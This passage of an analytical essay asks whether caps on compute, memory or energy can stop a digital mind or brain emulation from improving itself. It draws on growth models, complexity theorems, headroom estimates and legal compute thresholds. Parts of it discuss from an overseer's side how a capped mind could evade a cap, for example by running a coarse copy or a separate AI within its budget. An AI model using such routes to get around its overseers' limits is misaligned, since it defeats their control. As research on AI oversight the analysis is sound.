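Self-sustaining acceleration requires both figures to exceed 1. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges he considered reasonable, and both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. In 37% of the draws, only the efficiency returns failed to exceed 1. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

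A digital person who could do every research task would remove the human bottleneck, so only efficiency would matter. Tadepalli's efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of draws, but he considers his model unsuited to fully automated research. Davidson and Houlden designed their model for that case. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating at first. They say they put little faith in the exact numbers.

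Davidson and Houlden also assume a large jump at the start, when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this 900-fold increase in labour would make software progress about eight times as fast. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would bring at least three years of ordinary AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. A lone mind would get that initial boost only if its cap allowed it as much hardware as such a company has.

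### Whether experiments hold research back

Computation for experiments may be scarcer than ideas. Researchers usually cannot tell whether a change to a model works until they train or run the changed model. If a mind came up with a thousand times as many ideas but could run only as many experiments as before, most of the ideas would remain untested.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson alone, calculates how tight this limit could be. It uses a standard economic formula:

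Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, and L is the labour of thinking. Davidson sets the weight α to 0.5. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1, Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however many researchers there are.

With ρ at −1, the ceiling is twice the original pace. At −0.5 it is 4 times, at −0.2 it is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is 1,024 times. Researchers at Epoch AI had used about −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of roughly 6 times. Estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

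Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while a self-improving mind might change that ratio by many factors of ten. The estimates also describe hiring more workers, not making the same workers smarter or faster. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, the limit would hardly matter early on but could become important after labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

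Davidson's strongest argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When training a model of given ability takes half as much computation, a mind can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same hardware. A sceptic could answer that only experiments on models near the size of the largest ones count, and that efficiency does not increase the number of those experiments. Davidson again replies that, over the previous decade, algorithmic progress did not slow even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

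Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose work Tadepalli cites, used four AI companies' spending on researchers and research compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. The elasticity is high when more of one input can easily make up for less of the other, and zero when it cannot. They got 2.58 when they counted compute directly, and −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. They prefer the second version, but the data include a good deal of guesswork.

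The second result may be less discouraging for a mind with capped compute than for a company. Companies keep building larger models, so a full-size test takes more compute each year. If a mind stays the same size, a test on a copy of itself takes no more compute than before, and may take less as its software improves.

A rough calculation suggests that whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down can depend on whether experiments come to need less compute. If labour grew 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, and total research compute grew as fast as the compute used for each innovation in Barnett's catalogue, then combined research effort in Greenblatt's formula also grew about 2.4-fold a year. With efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year, r is about 1.03, just above the threshold of 1. If the compute needed for an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed for thinking, r stays at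 1.03 and progress speeds up very slightly. If the number of experiments stays fixed, a mind's growing efficiency raises only the labour part, and r falls to 0.55 × 1.03, or about 0.57. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about a third longer than the one before. Barnett's figures are only a stand-in for total research compute.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the threshold is much further away. He estimates that even if AI did all the research, the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that AI companies have needed exponentially growing resources to keep up their pace, and that the data show no sign of runaway acceleration. Naam wrote in September 2026, before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. That finding weakens his last argument but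 does not refute his argument about resources, because Anthropic's resources were growing too. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Even with r above 1, growth may not run away as the simplest models predict. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) shows that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time taken by each loop, from one improvement to the next, rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential.

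A cap on the rate of computation makes it hard to keep shortening each cycle of self-improvement. An experiment of 6 × 10^22 FLOP would take a mind capped at 10^17 FLOP/s about a week, even if it used all its compute and interpreted the result instantly. To shorten the cycle further, the mind would have to keep finding ways to learn as much from smaller experiments.

### One mind against a whole field

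Suppose a mind with a fixed compute budget spends 20% of it on searching for improvements, and its efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year, the rate Gundlach got from the NanoGPT speedrun. After t years, the other 80% does 0.8 × 1.6^t times as much work as the whole budget did at the start. This reaches 1 after ln(1.25)/ln(1.6), or 0.47 years, when the mind gets as much other work done each day as it did before it began searching. It takes about eleven months from the start to make up for the work it missed. After two years, it does about twice as much other work each day as it did at the start.

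If the gain is 1.24-fold a year, the rate for new training recipes without new text, the mind needs about a year to return to its original output and two years to make up the lost work. At either rate, a mind that expects to exist for decades has a good reason to search for better algorithms. The example's weak point is its assumption that one mind could improve this quickly alone.

Both rates come from many people's work, and the speedrun rate also leaves out the compute that contestants used for trial runs. A single mind would usually add only a little to others' existing research.

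To illustrate this in the growth model with invented figures, suppose the methods a mind starts with took 10,000 researcher-years to develop, and its search is equivalent to the work of 100 researchers. In the first year, it adds 1% to the cumulative effort, and with r at 1.07, its efficiency rises by about 1.1%. It takes about 21 years to recover a fifth of its budget and about 63 years to double its efficiency, even though r is above the threshold of 1. Whether r exceeds 1 determines whether progress accelerates, but the initial speed depends on how much research the mind can do compared with what others have already done. Any mind whose cap keeps it near the ability of one person can likely do little by comparison.

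A lone mind may also be less inventive than a research field of the same size. Salvaggio argues that AI agents with the same training tend to settle on the same tasks, and that repeated self-improvement needs more variety. A capped mind that ran a hundred copies of itself would face this problem, whereas a hundred human researchers have different educations and often disagree about what to try. But copies can share everything they learn, and a mind can focus on its own weaknesses, which general research may ignore.

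However, a mind that can read may also adopt methods that others have already paid to discover. In Barnett's catalogue, DeepSeek, one of the leading developers of open models, had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 and took the rest from others. Even that may overstate its share, because developers are more likely to cite their own work. If nostalgebraist is right, part of Anthropic's recent acceleration also came from adopting other people's methods.

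Adopting a method takes much less compute than discovering it, because others have already run the failed attempts. Suppose a mind uses 2% of its compute budget to read and test published work, and this raises its efficiency 1.6-fold a year. The efficiency gain makes up for the diverted compute in about sixteen days. The mind's compute cap then has little effect on how quickly new methods appear, since researchers elsewhere find them on their own hardware.

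Many published methods apply only when developers train a model from the beginning, so an existing mind would have to train a replacement for some part of itself to use them. A cap of 10^17 FLOP/s would allow this, since a fifth of a year's budget is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for nearly fifty training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical size for notable models in 2023. A brain emulation has less to gain from these methods, because techniques for training a Transformer may not apply to a copied brain. It would benefit more from research on running emulations with less compute.

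Access also depends on what developers publish. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right, a capped mind that obtained the same information could improve faster without new hardware.

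## Evidence from theory

A mind's software cannot become more efficient forever, whether the mind discovers better methods or reads about them, because any task on given hardware has a best possible program. Mathematicians can prove that such limits exist, but for most useful abilities nobody knows where they lie. Estimates of how much more efficient a whole mind's software could become range from a few orders of magnitude to seventeen.

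### Every cap puts something out of reach

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that a computer given enough extra time can solve problems that no program could solve within the old limit. They proved it by constructing such a problem. Suppose the limit is a million steps. The task is to take the text of any program, run the program on its own text for a million steps, and give the opposite of its yes-or-no answer. No program that always finishes within a million steps can do this, because it would give the wrong answer when given its own text. A program with somewhat more time can do it by simulating the other program and reversing the answer. So for any cap on computing time, there are questions that no software can answer within the cap.

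A counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon in 1949 suggests that limited hardware puts most questions out of reach. A function that takes 30 yes-or-no inputs and returns one yes-or-no output has about 1.07 billion possible inputs, so there are 2^(1.07 billion) different functions of this kind. Suppose the hardware is a circuit of 10 million simple gates, each of which combines two signals into one. About 50 bits are enough to describe a gate and its connections, so there are at most about 2^(505 million) such circuits. Together they can compute only a vanishingly small fraction of the functions, however the gates are arranged.

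A counting argument also limits memory. A store of m bits has 2^m possible states, so no compression method lets a mind reliably recall more than m bits of random data. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) extends this limit from storing facts to the ability to learn. Legg's predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each next symbol, and it has learned the sequence once it stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

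Any predictor gets every symbol wrong in a sequence where each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess. A program can generate this sequence with only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time and data, so extra computation cannot make up for a program that is too short. This means a cap on memory rules out some abilities that a cap on computation alone would permit.

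But the sequences behind this result are very strange. Legg also proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate, which covers anything a real mind is likely to meet. It tries every program of up to n bits, so by the hundredth symbol it performs about 6 × 10^60 steps. A mind with little memory can therefore substitute computation for knowledge in principle, but not within any realistic compute cap. Legg notes that the original argument still works if complexity takes computing time into account.

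Another theorem in the same paper shows that beyond a certain complexity, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits, no proof within a given formal system can confirm that any particular predictor is that general. Anyone who wants such a predictor, including a mind trying to improve itself, has to rely on experiment.

### Why the limits are hard to find for useful tasks

The proven limits are usually much weaker for problems people want to solve than for those nobody needs to solve, such as contradicting programs about themselves or computing random functions. One basic task is to decide whether all the items in a list are different. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the known minimum circuit size for problems like this grew only in proportion to the length of the list, which is little more than the size needed to read it. In November 2026 an OpenAI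 model proved that the minimum for this task grows faster, by an extra factor that is a power of the logarithm of the length. But Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) lists the numerical value of that power as still open, so the theorem does not give the number of gates needed for a list of a million items.

The best known method for solving a problem can take far more operations than the proven minimum. The permanent of a table of numbers is a sum of products, like the determinant but without any minus signs. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that the number of operations (additions and multiplications) needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's width, n. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's minimum is exp(c × (log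 n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while the best known methods take about 2^n operations. If c were 1, the minimum for a table 100 wide would be about 2,000 operations, while the best known method would take roughly 10^30. The best possible program could take any number of operations between the two.

Theorists have often filled such gaps with conjectures. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. It held that, for some positive c, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers had used the hypothesis to derive limits for many other problems, such as finding a group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. In October 2026,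 OpenAI and Anthropic each proved the hypothesis false. An overseer who had relied on it to argue that a compute cap kept some search problem out of reach would no longer have had a valid argument.

The discovery probably took little computation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. If each token took 10^12 FLOP, which is only a guess, a mind capped at 10^17 FLOP/s could have completed the successful run in less than three minutes.

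Even so, the new algorithm would not help that mind solve any real formula. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. No computer could store such a formula. The theorem describes how running time increases as problems grow without limit, whereas a cap applies to one machine and the problems that fit on it. A method can also become much faster in practice with no change in its growth rate, as linear programming solvers did.

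The same caution applies to P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem, which is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Aaronson puts the probability that the answer is no at 96%. If the answer were yes, and the method were practical, a mind could find proofs, plans and designs about as easily as it can check them, which would leave vast room for improvement in such work. A proof that the answer is no would apply to the hardest cases as they grow, and would not set a limit on a particular mind. Existing solvers already handle many large problems that are easier than these.

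### A task with a known limit

Multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) takes up most of the computation in current neural networks. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81. Theorists write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach.

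Over the next five decades, researchers lowered the upper limit on ω to about 2.371. The only proven lower limit was 2, which follows from the answer having n² entries. Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers often conjectured that 2 was the true value. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof, which starts by assuming that some method has an exponent below 2.25. Such a method could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether the items in a list are all different. But a separate theorem, used to prove the new minimum for that task, sets a size below which these networks cannot shrink, so the faster method cannot exist.

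The table shows what each exponent would mean for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring the constant factors in front of n^ω.

| Exponent | Status | Operations | Saving over schoolbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Schoolbook method | 10^12 | 1 |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 1.7 × 10^11 | about 6 |
| 2.371 | Best method in 2024 | 3 × 10^9 | about 330 |
| 2.25 | Proven limit | 10^9 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Earlier conjecture | 10^8 | 10,000 |

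So the possible saving over the schoolbook method at this size is about 1,000-fold, a tenth of what the popular conjecture implied. Maier reports that OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for every size, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. At n = 10,000, the saving in multiplications therefore cannot exceed 2,000-fold, whatever the constant factors. An overseer could use a limit in this form because it applies to a task of a specific size.

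The achievable saving is probably much smaller. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the record-holding methods of the time had such large constant factors that they beat methods like Strassen's only for extremely large matrices. Maier does not expect the new results to change practical computing either.

The proof of this limit surprised theorists. Bill Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had thought 2.25 might be the best exponent, but had never imagined that anyone would prove it. Aaronson had expected any lower limit above 2 to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes a second limit that OpenAI found the same day, for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from the 1960s takes about N log N operations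 for N data points, and the true minimum for circuits of this kind is close to N times the square root of log N. For a million points, a better algorithm could therefore reduce the number of operations by a factor of only about 4.5, again ignoring constant factors.

More limits of this sort may be found, but together they will not cap a mind's ability. If matrix multiplication took 90% of a mind's computation, making it 1,000 times cheaper in computation would cut the total by a factor of slightly less than ten, because the other 10% would remain. But the theorem covers only exact products of full matrices. A mind can use smaller matrices, skip most of them for a given token, or look up a stored result, and it can tolerate small errors. Most of the gains in the training experiments came from changes to what the network computed, which no theorem about multiplication restricts.

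### Estimates for a whole mind

Theorems do not settle how much general ability can improve, so researchers have compared machines with the human brain. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a Forethought research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training efficiency could rise by 9 to 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with a midpoint of 13.

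They assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years. They also assume that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, based on the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matching the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, the brain learns about 100,000 times more efficiently, so training efficiency could improve by at least that much.

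They then add 4 to 12 more for ways to beat the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and they could often choose better material. Evolution searched blindly, and it had to make brains out of living cells and fit them inside a skull. Some people learn far better than others, which suggests the typical brain is not the best possible.

The assumption about GPT-6 is the easiest to test against later evidence. Sam McCandlish has said that Anthropic trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, which suggests that strong models need much less than 10^29 FLOP. If models like these are roughly as able as a person, the first part of the estimate falls from five orders of magnitude to two at most, and the total to between 6 and 14. This comparison is crude, since the models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

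The figure for human learning is also uncertain. If the brain performs a hundred times more useful computation than Davidson and his co-authors assume, a lifetime of learning takes 10^26 FLOP and the first part disappears, leaving 4 to 12 orders of magnitude of headroom. Their figure also leaves out evolution, which found the brain's starting design through an immense search. A mind without that design may need to use some of its own compute budget to find an equivalent.

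The added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude matter most and have the least evidence. Davidson and his co-authors call their work a rough note, and a range that covers a factor of 100 million reflects ignorance more than measurement. Part of the estimated gain comes from better data, which a mind with a fixed compute budget would have to use some of that budget to obtain. The estimate is also for training compute, so it does not directly show how much faster a finished mind could run.

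At the rates seen so far, even 13 orders of magnitude would take about 64 years (at the speedrun's 1.6-fold a year) or 27 years (at 3-fold) to use up. Whether a mind could sustain either rate depends on the returns to research, r.

Under a cap on energy, better chips would add to this headroom. Today's chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule. The note cites an estimate by Epoch AI that current technology could improve this about 200-fold. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. By the note's calculation, conventional computing could reach about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule under this limit, roughly 3 million times today's figure. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could go further if anyone can make it practical.

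In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell says he thinks the room for better software is much smaller. He estimates that training a network to match a human brain takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. He argues that evolution explored circuits for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar designs in several separate lineages, and that AI researchers have now rediscovered them. A radically better design would therefore have to be very hard to find. Cannell says he has found potential for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of improvement, but expects that building a powerful AGI at all will use up much of it.

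Cannell was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the brain is far from efficient. One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that it uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Cannell replies that coming close to this minimum would require reversible computers, which would be much larger, slower or less reliable. This part of the dispute is relevant to a cap on energy but not to a cap on FLOP.

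Yudkowsky's other argument does concern the number of operations. A neuron can perform only about a hundred sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform a billion. Some tasks need far fewer operations if each step can use the result of the last, so a chip should be able to do a brain's work with fewer operations in total. Cannell answers that a chip working one step at a time leaves most of its circuits idle. This is a good answer if the cap is on chips, but idle circuits don't count toward a cap on operations, so Yudkowsky's argument still applies there. The argument does not show how many operations would be saved.

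Cannell also argues that video game programmers got the most out of each generation of hardware within a few years, and that nobody will ever run a modern game engine on an Atari. But hippke's chess experiments suggest that making full use of hardware can take much longer, since a 1990s desktop computer could have matched Kasparov with software that nobody wrote until many years later. Evolution's long search is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it favoured brains that used little energy and fitted in a skull, and did not directly reward using fewer operations.

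In the comments on the post, one reader asked why Einstein could do so much more science than an average person with about the same amount of brain. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such differences. He added that about 100 billion people have lived and none seems to have been ten times as able as John von Neumann, so the human design probably levels off near von Neumann's ability. Even if he is right, this limits what small variations on one design can do, and a digital mind could change the design. Another reader objected that Cannell's reasoning would also have ruled out humans surpassing other animals. In his post, Cannell treats that as a single transition, in which language let people accumulate knowledge across generations. A third reader expected software gains of one to three orders of magnitude before slow and expensive hardware changes became necessary.

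Efficiency gains since Cannell wrote do not settle the matter. At 3-fold a year, efficiency has risen about 50-fold since April 2023, well within the few orders of magnitude Cannell allowed. At Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, it has risen about 4,000-fold, which would be most of what Cannell allowed, although much of that gain came from better data. McCandlish's figure fits fairly well with Cannell's range for matching a brain, but it does not show that 10^22 FLOP could never be enough.

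Both sides may be right about different tasks. Cannell points out that Go is simple enough for a small network to master, so most of a brain's capacity is wasted on the game and a specialised program has a huge advantage. He thinks the real world has no such limit, and larger networks will keep predicting it better. If so, a mind with fixed compute might become thousands of times more efficient at many narrow jobs while its general understanding improved much less.

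### How much detail an emulation needs

How much an emulation could gain from better algorithms on fixed hardware depends partly on how closely the software has to imitate biology. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to run a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. A model that tracks when each neuron fires and how strongly neurons are connected takes about 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into compartments and simulating the electrical currents in them takes about 10^22, and adding the chemistry of metabolism raises the total to about 10^25. Simulating individual molecules would take about 10^43.

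Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how much computation is enough to do what a brain does, by any method. Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be necessary. He warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

Suppose engineers can at first make emulations work only with the electrical model, so an overseer caps compute at 10^22 FLOP/s. If they later learn that the firing model is enough, the same emulation can run 10,000 times faster under that cap and live through a year in about 53 minutes, without anyone inventing a better way of thinking. A memory limit would not prevent this speedup either, because Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that both models need about 10,000 terabytes, but it would prevent the emulation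 from using the freed compute to run thousands of copies.

Whether the person survives the change is a separate question. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees. On this view, a coarser model that preserved them would be about as good as ordinary survival, and one that lost some would be a partial loss. Someone who thinks a person cannot outlive their biological brain would say the original person was already gone when engineers made the emulation. Consciousness may also depend on some process that the coarser model leaves out. The new version might then experience less, or nothing, without any test of memory, personality or behaviour revealing it.

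An emulation might well refuse to take that risk, but its refusal would do little to protect the overseer. The emulation could keep its own detailed model and use 0.01% of its compute budget to run a coarse copy beside it at the same speed. Running both would take about twice the memory, so a memory limit would help here. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the emulation could instead use a ten-millionth of its compute to run an AI of human ability, which would not need to be the same person as anyone.

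### The cap that would guarantee no growth

Suppose an overseer wants to be certain that a mind will never become more capable than it is today. Let C be the compute the mind uses now and H the headroom at its present level of ability, so that the best possible program would match its performance with C/H compute. Under any cap above C/H, that program would have spare compute that it could use to do better. To rule out improvement no matter what the mind learns, the overseer must set the cap at C/H or lower.

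But the present mind does not have the best possible program. Under that cap it would have to run H times more slowly, even if it had enough memory to run. The table shows the effect for several values of H.

| Headroom H | What might produce it | Time to live through one day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A reduction in operations like the speedrun's since 2019 | 30 days |
| 1,000 | "A few" orders of magnitude, as Cannell allows | 2.7 years |
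| 10,000 | A switch from the electrical model to the firing model | 27 years |
| 10^13 | The midpoint of Forethought's range, if it applied to running compute | 27 billion years |

Even at the smallest of these values, a digital person would miss most of what happened around them. At the largest, a mind that now uses 10^17 FLOP/s would have 10,000 FLOP/s, less than a 1980s personal computer with a maths chip.

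The overseer could avoid the slowdown by giving the mind the best possible program along with the lower cap. Someone would have to find that program first, and there is no general way to confirm that no better program exists. For an emulation, it would also mean replacing the brain model with something that might not be the same person.

If the overseer can accept some growth in ability, the cap can be higher. Suppose today's version of the mind would need M times its present compute, C, to reach a dangerous level of ability, and let H now stand for the headroom at that level. The highest safe cap is then C × M/H, so the present mind can run at full speed only if M is at least as large as H.

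The mind scores 60 points today on the earlier reference curve. If danger begins at 80 points, two tenfold increases in compute away, M is 100. The overseer could then safely allow about three times the present compute if the headroom is 30, but only a tenth of it if the headroom is 1,000.

An overseer can estimate M by giving the approved version extra compute and testing it in a secure setting. H is much harder to estimate because it depends on programs that nobody has written. Some proposals would lower the cap as better programs appear. The overseer then doesn't need to know H in advance, but has to notice each improvement in time.

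## Evidence from compute limits in law and in proposals

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny, and several writers have proposed legal caps on it. These thresholds and caps go out of date as methods improve, so someone has to decide when to raise or lower them, and by how much.

### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may still train and sell the model, but must test it for serious risks and report incidents, among other duties. So the threshold determines which developers get extra scrutiny but doesn't limit how capable a model can be. Lawmakers amended the Act in May 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated this October), but the amended text keeps the 10^25 figure (European Commission, *Article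 51*). The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements. The article doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) states that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models. As companies spend more on training, more models pass 10^25, so meeting this aim requires a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had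 still not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

Keeping the threshold at a constant level of ability would mean lowering it instead. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate cited in Aguirre's *Close the Gates* (2024). DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, both below the threshold. OpenAI's 2023 report gives GPT-4 a score of 86.4% on MMLU, and DeepSeek's 2025 paper gives R1 90.8%. The gap is much larger on the science questions of GPQA, where GPT-4 scores about 39% and R1 71.5%. Part of R1's advantage comes from reasoning at length before it answers, which uses compute that the threshold doesn't count. Still, models below the threshold now match or beat a model that was above it in 2023. If efficiency has risen 3-fold a year, 10^25 FLOP now achieves what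 would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 three years ago.

The Act allows for this by letting the Commission also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. If McCandlish's figure for this year's Claude models counts compute the same way, most of them fall below that threshold, even though Anthropic is a leading developer.

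### DeepSeek under export controls

The United States has come closer to limiting compute itself by restricting which chips Chinese companies can buy. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with nearly the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. A second round of controls ended those sales a year later.

Under chip export controls, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta, which faced no such controls, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much, to train Llama 3.1 405B. V3 still beat that model on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

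The controls never fixed how much compute DeepSeek had, so this case is not an experiment on compute caps. The company bought its H800s legally, and its parent had reportedly bought about 10,000 older A100 chips before the controls began. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built without the controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money, so with more chips it might have trained something better. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B also makes DeepSeek look better because the Llama model was inefficient.

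It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the shortage. DeepSeek designed its software around the slow connections, for example by sending each token to specialised parts on at most four machines. This reduces waiting time but leaves the number of operations about the same. Much of the saving in operations came from the mixture-of-experts design, which companies with plenty of chips also use. DeepSeek had also taken most of V3's innovations from other developers, by Barnett's count, and OpenAI has accused it of training on the output of OpenAI's models. A mind cut off from the rest of the field could not draw on either source. The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 also excludes the experiments before the final run.

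Finally, people study DeepSeek because it succeeded. Many other Chinese developers worked under the same controls, and a fair test of whether scarcity makes developers more inventive would count them all. DeepSeek alone is poor evidence for that claim, though it is good evidence that a fairly modest training run can produce a strong model.

### Old abilities spread while the leaders advance

DeepSeek reached abilities that others had already shown with more compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this should keep happening and why the leaders can still stay ahead. They measure the combined effect of cheaper hardware and better algorithms as the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in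 2017 to $5 by 2021.

Such a fall has an access effect, which is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual each keep their spending constant. The large company reaches a new ability first, and the others reach it later, as it gets cheaper. By then the large company has used the same improvements to move further ahead.

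The argument assumes that everyone has equal access to improvements and uses only models they train themselves. Secret methods and growing budgets would widen the lead, while releasing trained models would narrow it. A performance ceiling would also narrow it. For example, once a program reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, its owner gains little from further efficiency, and others catch up.

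A compute cap can keep a mind less able than larger minds even while its own ability keeps rising. Suppose a mind has a hundredth of the largest mind's compute and both adopt the same methods. It reaches the larger mind's present ability after about ten years if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, four years at 3-fold, or two at 10-fold. Whether that is dangerous depends partly on what the larger minds can do by then. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* suggests that leading developers could use this time to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. It warns that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be much easier than defence.

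*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer with a fixed compute budget to one whose budget grows exponentially, while both benefit from better methods. It shows that the choice of measure can determine whether the performance gap between them appears to close. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without a maximum, the gap persists unless performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute.

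Whether small models catch up with large ones on an ability can depend on how much of that ability is needed. Small models will eventually finish two-hour tasks about as reliably as large ones, but an engineer who wants an AI to handle the longest possible task will always prefer a large model. An overseer who worries about one particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, should therefore expect a capped mind to acquire it eventually if methods keep improving, even if that mind never catches up on harder tasks.

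### Aguirre's caps

Anthony Aguirre wants to stop the largest minds from being built. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any output of an AI model, and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which the model runs. When he wrote, no AI system had been trained with as much as 10^27 FLOP. Governments could enforce the limits through the chips, which would stop working unless their authorization was renewed regularly.

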